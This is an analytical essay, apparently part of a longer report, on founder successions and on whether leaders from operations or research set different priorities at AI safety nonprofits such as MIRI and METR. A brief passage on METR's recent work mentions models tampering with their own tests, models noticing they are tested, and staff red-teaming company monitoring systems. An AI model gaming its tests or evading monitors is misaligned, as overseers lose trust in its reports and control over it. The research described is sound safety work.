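Evidence on nonprofit founders consists mostly of interviews and case studies. *Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018), which draws on Bridgespan's research, argues that a founder can help by staying in a different role, provided that the board and the new leader agree on what the role is. It disagrees with the usual advice that founders should, as a general rule, make a clean break because staff will otherwise keep turning to them. Safety nonprofits have mostly kept their founders on in different roles, though not necessarily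 because of this advice.

### Why some handovers last

BERI's handover has lasted longest among these cases. Bernath took over in 2019, and BERI has since changed leaders again without bringing its founder back. The change at MIRI had lasted more than three years by August 2026. METR's arrangement lasted about ten months before Abele's leave.

A handover can last even if the founder stays. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both stayed at MIRI, and Bourgon is still chief executive. Leaving, as Critch did, does help, because a founder with a full-time job elsewhere can't go back to approving budgets.

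The number of people who could run the organization in an emergency may matter more. When Bourgon moved up, MIRI had Alex Vermeer ready to become COO. If Bourgon had gone on leave after ten months, the board could have considered at least two colleagues with long experience of MIRI's management, besides Soares. METR was a much younger organization, and six months after Abele's leave began, it was still looking for people who knew how to manage teams. METR may have had few alternatives to Barnes in February 2025, though it has not said whom it considered.

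How much technical judgment the successor needs probably matters too. BERI's executive director can do an excellent job without knowing whether a particular experiment was sound, but METR's chief executive has to defend measurements that AI companies and governments may dispute. Someone without research training can do that with good advice, but in a crisis a board is likely to feel safer with the founder.

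None of this means that METR's handover failed. METR has never said that the structure stopped working, and a leave of absence can interrupt any arrangement. Because Barnes stayed on as head of research, METR had someone available who already knew its staff, donors and research. If she had left for a university in April 2024, the handover would have looked more complete, but METR would have been in more trouble ten months later.

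A founder who stays nearby may undermine the new chief executive's authority, but also gives the board someone who can step in if the chief executive leaves. Which matters more depends on how likely the chief executive is to leave and how many other people could take over. A nonprofit of 20 people with one experienced manager probably benefits from keeping the founder available. At one with a strong COO and several capable directors, a founder who keeps reopening decisions may do more harm than good.

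## Whether leaders from operations set different priorities

When a founder steps back, the board's choice of successor may change what the organization does. Someone who has spent ten years on budgets and hiring might put a spare $500,000 into more managers and a better finance system, while a researcher might spend it on experiments. Management scholars have argued for decades that leaders' careers influence such choices, and have tested the idea on companies, hospitals and universities. A few recent leadership changes at AI safety nonprofits allow a rough comparison.

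### How a career might affect a leader's choices

*Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) argued that the backgrounds of top managers partly predict an organization's strategy and performance. Executives face more information than anyone could take in, so they notice what their experience has taught them to look for. An important part of that experience is their functional background, the kind of work they did for most of their earlier careers.

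Hambrick and Mason wrote that people in "output functions", such as marketing, sales and product research, look for growth and new products, while people in "throughput functions", such as production and accounting, make the existing process run better. They expected executives from output functions to favor innovation and advertising, and those from throughput functions to favor automation and newer equipment. They also expected output experience to be more useful in turbulent industries and throughput experience in stable ones.

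Nonprofit operations is mostly throughput work. Research is closer to an output function, since a research nonprofit produces papers and tests of AI models. The theory therefore predicts that a former COO will focus more on systems and efficiency, and that a former researcher will start more new projects. Because AI changes so quickly, Hambrick and Mason would probably have expected the researcher to do better.

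Limited experimental evidence suggests that people see problems in terms of their own function. Dearborn and Simon (1958) gave 23 executives at one company the same business case and asked them to name the most important problem facing the firm in the case. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. The result would have been considerably weaker if one sales executive had answered differently, and Walsh (1988) found little sign of the bias in a larger group of managers.

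Goodall (2012), in *A Theory of Expert Leadership*, makes a stronger claim, which is about performance. She argues that organizations do best under leaders who have excelled at the core work themselves, and she writes the theory as a function:

EL = f(IK, IE, LC)

Expert leadership depends on inherent knowledge, industry experience and leadership capabilities. Inherent knowledge means technical knowledge of the core work and high ability at it. Goodall expects expert leaders to recognize and hire better people, give them more freedom and less administrative work, and invest more in research. She also expects staff to find expert leaders more credible.

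Goodall classes even a manager who has spent a whole career in hospitals as "peripheral", because the core workers in a hospital are doctors. By the same rule, Malo Bourgon's eleven years at MIRI would not have made him an expert leader of a research institute. A brilliant researcher who can't manage people wouldn't qualify either, because the theory also requires management skill.

The core work also differs between safety nonprofits. It is research at METR, mostly events and support for local groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and administration at BERI. Elizabeth Cooper, who came from finance and operations, would therefore count as the expert at BERI.

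### Companies, universities and hospitals

The best evidence that careers affect priorities comes from company research budgets. *CEO Characteristics and Firm R&D Spending* (Barker and Mueller, 2002) examined 172 publicly traded companies using data from around 1990. It compared each company's research spending per employee with its industry average, then examined whether the differences were related to the chief executives' ages, shareholdings, education and careers.

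Companies spent more on research if their chief executives had substantial experience in marketing, engineering or research, or an advanced degree in science. This fits Hambrick and Mason's prediction about output functions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How CEO Characteristics Affect R&D Spending*, the characteristics of chief executives explained between 11% and 14% of the variation in relative spending. That is a large share for one person's characteristics, but it includes the effect of age, which was most strongly associated with spending, so careers alone explain less.

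In INFORMS's *Want Innovative CEO's?* (2002), Barker speculated that executives from law, accounting, finance or administration may feel that conserving cash is the "right thing to do". The study had a separate category for production and operations, but its main findings concern other careers, so it is little help in predicting what a former COO would do.

A company that already plans to do more research may hire an engineer to lead it. Barker and Mueller adjusted for size, ownership, past performance and diversification, but they couldn't adjust for each board's plans. They found that the link between chief executives' characteristics and research spending was stronger among those who had been in the job longer, as one would expect if leaders gradually reshape budgets to suit their own preferences. But the same pattern would appear if boards kept the chief executives they agreed with and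 replaced the rest.

Goodall's own evidence is about results rather than priorities. In one study she compared the positions of the top 100 universities in a global ranking with how often other scholars had cited their presidents' work. Higher-ranked universities tended to have presidents whose work was cited more often. This could easily be because famous universities can attract famous scholars. Goodall cites research finding that soccer managers who had played in the top division were more likely to manage top-division teams. Sorting of this kind would produce a correlation even if leaders made no difference.

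A second study followed research universities over time and found that those led by better scholars performed better some years later. This is more convincing because the leaders were appointed before the better performance. But a university already planning to improve its research might choose a scholar to lead the effort and hire better researchers at the same time, which could also explain the result.

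For *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), Goodall traced the careers of 300 chief executives at hospitals ranked in the American top 100 for cancer, digestive disorders or heart treatment. Having a physician in charge was associated with an extra 8 or 9 points on an 80-point quality scale, which put physician-run hospitals about 25% above the average. She warned in *The best hospitals are run by physicians* (Healthcare in Europe, 2011) that results from a single point in time don't prove that doctors make the best heads of hospitals. The ranking also included a hospital's reputation among specialists, who may think more highly of one led by an eminent doctor.

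Later studies that compared chief executives directly have mostly not found the same advantage. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) started from 6,162 hospitals, about 30% of which had taken part in the surveys the researchers used. Patients were more willing to recommend hospitals with physician chief executives. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found no significant link between having a physician chief executive and patient ratings or safety grades. *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact* (2024) compared safety grades at academic hospitals and found that those led by doctors without business training did about as well as those led by people with no medical education.

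The wider literature gives Goodall more support. All but one of the studies in a 2016 review, *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, linked clinicians in leadership roles to better care. But those roles include many posts below chief executive, and some samples were tiny, with one study covering only 14 hospitals. The review also cites research suggesting that doctors without management training may be worse at handling money. If most of the benefit comes from having a doctor on the leadership team, a manager with a strong medical director might do just as well as chief executive.

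It is also possible that chief executives have little effect on large organizations, whatever their background. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2018) studied English public hospitals, partly by following chief executives who moved from one hospital to another. If a good leader improves results, there should be some improvement at that leader's next hospital too. Janke and colleagues found little evidence of this, and the reason wasn't that better leaders had gone to the worst hospitals. Chief executives' pay varied a good deal, so the people hiring them seemed to believe that they differed in ability.

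Those hospitals had an average of 4,500 employees. The researchers note in their VoxEU column that giving managers more power has improved results at smaller public bodies such as schools. A safety nonprofit with 40 staff is much more like a school than a hospital system. Its chief executive may personally approve every new project, so the leader's background is more likely to matter.

Hwang and Powell (2009), in *The Rationalization of Charity*, surveyed 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed their executive directors. They distinguished professionals in a field, such as doctors or social workers, from professional managers. Charities with full-time paid managers were more likely to have strategic plans, independent audits and quantitative program evaluations, and to use consultants. Training in a traditional profession did not have the same association.

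This is probably the most relevant finding for operations leaders, but it concerns how charities are run rather than what they work on. A charity can have an audit and a five-year plan whether it does research or lobbying. The cause is also uncertain, because a foundation that gives a charity $1 million may both require an audit and pay for the manager who arranges it.

### MIRI's turn from research to policy

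MIRI seems to be the clearest case of an organization changing its priorities around the time an operations leader took over. It spent most of its history on technical research, but by the time it announced Bourgon's promotion in October 2023, it was putting communications and policy first. He published a strategy along those lines in January 2024. MIRI's own statements suggest that the change had begun before he took over and was part of the reason for choosing him.

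MIRI had been losing confidence in its research for years. *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, reported that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the main line of research MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Soares was executive director at the time and remained in the post for another two years.

MIRI's turn to public argument also started under Soares. A staff member later recalled that by late December 2022 the institute was already calling on companies to stop working toward AI that could match people in every area. It had little hope that they would, and was mostly stating its long-standing views on principle. Bourgon's trial as chief executive began in February 2023. A month later, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful models.

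MIRI described its new leadership as "coinciding with" the shift in focus, which doesn't establish which came first. Soares said the political openings had appeared in "the past year or so", and he thought Bourgon could make better use of them. The openings therefore came before the leadership change and helped persuade Soares that MIRI needed a different kind of leader.

MIRI had practical reasons for the new strategy that were unrelated to operations. Its staff had long worried that talking about how powerful AI could become would make other people build it faster. By 2023 many of them thought so much money and attention had gone into AI that silence no longer helped. They had also learned from polls and media appearances that the public was much more receptive than they had expected.

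The change also made a research background less necessary for its chief executive. One reader asked why MIRI treated communications as separate from research, and a staff member replied that what it needed to communicate was "nowhere near the research frontier". A chief executive needs to understand mathematical research programs in depth to choose between them, but needs other skills if the job is mainly to get a familiar argument to more people.

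Bourgon may still have affected how far the change went. The same staff member who described MIRI's position in late 2022 said its optimism about policy mostly came in 2023, when Bourgon was already on trial or in the job. Its plans also kept changing after he took over. In late 2023 MIRI's staff doubted that they should deal much with policymakers themselves, which was outside their expertise, but by February 2024 the institute had a technical governance team. Nobody outside MIRI can tell how much of this Soares would have done.

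Even if Bourgon caused some of the shift toward communications, it doesn't fit Hambrick and Mason's theory well. They would expect someone from a throughput function to concentrate on efficiency, but communications is closer to marketing, an output function. MIRI's researchers also moved in this direction. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the institute's best-known piece of public advocacy, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

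Other groups, led by researchers, did similar things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures from leading scientists and executives for a one-sentence warning about extinction. Both groups acted within months of ChatGPT's release, when newspapers and governments had suddenly become interested in the subject.

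### Priorities at four other organizations

Leadership changes at four other organizations provide some contrast. The table shows each organization's stated priorities, which can differ from its spending.

| Organization and new leader | Leader's main earlier work | Priorities before | Priorities after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Malo Bourgon (2023) | Operations | Technical research, then increasingly public warnings | Policy and communications, with some research |
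| 80,000 Hours, Niel Bowerman (2024) | Research and operations | Several world problems, with AI at the top | Mainly AI |
| CEA, Zachary Robinson (2024) | Consulting, chief of staff | Effective altruism in general | Effective altruism in general |
| METR, Emma Abele (2024) | Chief of staff | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Testing models for dangerous abilities |
| METR, Beth Barnes (2025) | Research | Testing models for dangerous abilities | The same, plus unintended behavior and how to detect it |
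| Center for Humane Technology, Julie Guirado (2026) | Finance and operations | The incentives behind social media and AI | The incentives behind social media and AI |

The largest change in priorities besides MIRI's happened at 80,000 Hours under Bowerman, who has a research doctorate. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its main aim was now to help people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go safely. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Under Bowerman, it also started a video program and restarted its headhunting.

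Bowerman's doctorate is a poor explanation for 80,000 Hours' focus on AI. It is in climate physics, so if research training had made him favor his own subject, he would have prioritized climate change. He had also worked in operations. AI was already the organization's top priority before he took over, and the committee that chose him expected him to shift its strategy.

Bowerman's first years also included much operational change. On April 1, 2025, 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures and became two British nonprofits with separate boards. Only one is a registered charity, so the other can give advice that British regulators might not consider clearly charitable, such as advice to someone thinking of working for a company. From this part of his record alone, someone might guess that Bowerman was a lawyer or a former COO.

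CEA is a useful comparison because it had the same parent charities as 80,000 Hours and appointed its leader at almost the same time. The committee that chose Robinson to lead CEA had been open to large changes, but in 2024 he wrote that CEA would keep its "principles-first" approach, which means promoting effective altruism's way of thinking rather than any one cause, such as AI.

A leader with a doctorate narrowed 80,000 Hours to AI, while a former chief of staff kept CEA's focus broad. Their backgrounds may have had little to do with these choices. 80,000 Hours recommends careers, so if it believes one problem is far more urgent than the others, it makes sense to direct people there. CEA serves a movement that includes many people who mainly want to reduce poverty or animal suffering, and it could lose them by taking up a single cause.

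METR comes closest to a before-and-after test because it changed leaders twice. Soon after it became independent, METR said it was assessing whether the most advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic risks to society". While Abele was executive director, METR's *Head of People* posting described the same work in more alarming terms, as research into whether AI models had the ability to "permanently disempower humanity".

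METR responded to the US government more often while Abele was in charge. It lists three responses to official drafts and proposals between June and October 2024, compared with one in all of 2023. This could reflect an operations leader's interest in policy, or the government may have published more drafts for METR to respond to. The list also leaves out most of METR's research. METR's best-known paper, on the length of tasks that AI models can complete, came out in March 2025, just after Abele went on leave, so METR must have done much of the work while she was executive director.

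The bigger change came after Barnes returned. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new work on whether AI models would take catastrophic actions, in addition to whether they could. It also covers using one model to monitor another for hidden tasks, and models that tamper with their own tests. By November 2026, METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, and METR staff had tried to defeat the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI.

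Progress in AI explains much of this. METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models, and the models could often detect that they were being tested. A different chief executive would have faced the same problems. Abele and Barnes had also set METR's direction together in 2024, so no one from outside research ever led METR alone.

Guirado has led the Center for Humane Technology for only ten months. The center says she wants people to question popular ideas of "progress" and look at the incentives behind technology. Two of its founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, had already made a similar argument about AI in their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*. Guirado's work as COO included strategic planning, so her views may have influenced the center's strategy before she took charge. If so, any change in 2026 would understate her influence.

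### The Future of Humanity Institute under a researcher

If research-trained leaders neglect operations, the consequences may be visible at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005–2024: Final Report* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, discusses its strengths and failings.

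Much of what he admired matches Goodall's predictions about expert leaders. The institute hired unusual people and gave them a lot of freedom to work on questions that few other academics took seriously at the time. Several of those questions, including the risks of advanced AI, later became fields of research.

The institute struggled constantly with administration. One of its administrators invented a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many emails before the institute could spend one small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

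Sandberg thought the institute should have put more effort into its relationship with the faculty. He also thought it had partly failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew, a task that requires delegating work without creating too much bureaucracy. A chief executive from operations would probably have given both problems more attention.

It is much less clear that such a person would have saved the institute. It was part of a university, so it couldn't set up its own payroll or hire whom it liked. It also had capable operations staff, including Bowerman, who helped it raise money and expand. A director with more patience for faculty meetings might have kept it open longer but attracted researchers who were less original. Sandberg's report is one insider's view, and Oxford's administrators might describe the same years differently.

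### Why these cases prove so little

Boards often choose a leader to suit a strategy they already want, as MIRI seems to have done. This makes operations leaders look more influential than they are. For example, if every research institute that gave up on research then promoted its COO, it would look as though the COOs had made that decision.

A new chief executive who wants to change direction may not be able to if the founders keep control. *Exploring Nonprofit Executive Turnover* (Stewart, 2016) cites earlier work on founders who keep an "unhealthy" degree of power, sometimes from a seat on the board. If Bourgon had wanted to end all of MIRI's technical research in 2023, for example, he could not have stopped Soares and Yudkowsky from spending their separate research budgets.

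The way safety nonprofits promote people also hides differences between leaders from operations and leaders from research. They look for "context", and an operations manager who has enough of it will probably share most of the priorities of the researchers in charge. Managers who would have set different priorities are more likely to have left or been passed over. A COO from another sector might behave much more as Hambrick and Mason predicted, but boards in this field seldom appoint one.

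AI has changed so much since 2022 that almost every organization working on it has had to revise its plans. There have been too few leadership changes to separate the effect of a new chief executive from the effect of events in the same year.

### A comparison that could answer the question

Researchers could find more cases by comparing the executives named each year in safety nonprofits' tax filings or, for British charities, in their accounts. Stewart did this with the tax filings of 2,000 American nonprofits, picked at random from 13,902 in the arts, health and human services. She found that 441 of them, about 22%, had changed executives at least once between 2005 and 2012.

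The researcher would then exclude founders and classify the successors by the kind of work they had done for most of their careers. Whoever classifies them shouldn't know what each organization did afterward, or they might label Robinson a program leader or an operations leader, whichever fits the theory.

Spending is a better measure of priorities than mission statements. American nonprofits that file a full Form 990 have to describe their three largest programs and report what each one cost, so a researcher can often estimate how much went to research, policy or training. The researcher would need these figures for about three years before and after each change of leader.

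Suppose research falls from 70% to 50% of spending at one institute after a COO takes over, and from 70% to 60% at a similar institute where a researcher takes over the same year. Events that affected both institutes could explain 10 points of the first one's fall, leaving at most 10 that might be due to the COO's background. If the first institute's research share was already dropping quickly before the COO arrived, 10 points would be an overestimate. The job description the board wrote before its search would help show whether the board had already decided to change course.

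The main difficulty is finding enough cases. Suppose that research shares rise or fall for all sorts of other reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need this many changes of leader in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 36

Nine in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points. At Stewart's rate of 22% over eight years, about 13 of 60 safety nonprofits would change leaders, and only some of the successors would come from operations. The study could therefore detect only a very large effect unless it also included similar organizations, such as think tanks and environmental research groups.

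An experiment would avoid some of these problems. A researcher could give 80 nonprofit leaders the same description of a safety nonprofit with $2 million to spend, and ask each to divide the money among research, policy, communications and internal systems. This would be a more realistic version of Dearborn and Simon's test, with no founder or board to constrain the leaders' choices. But people may be freer with imaginary money. People who choose careers in operations may also have had different priorities from the start, in which case the career would not be the cause.

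Search committees may already have better evidence in their files. In 2023, about 20 candidates began drafting a strategy for CEA, all before any of them had the job. With the candidates' permission, someone could remove the names, ask independent readers to record what each candidate proposed to spend more or less on, and compare the drafts by the candidates' career backgrounds. Twenty drafts would be enough to detect only a large difference, but other organizations that set similar tasks could contribute their candidates' drafts.
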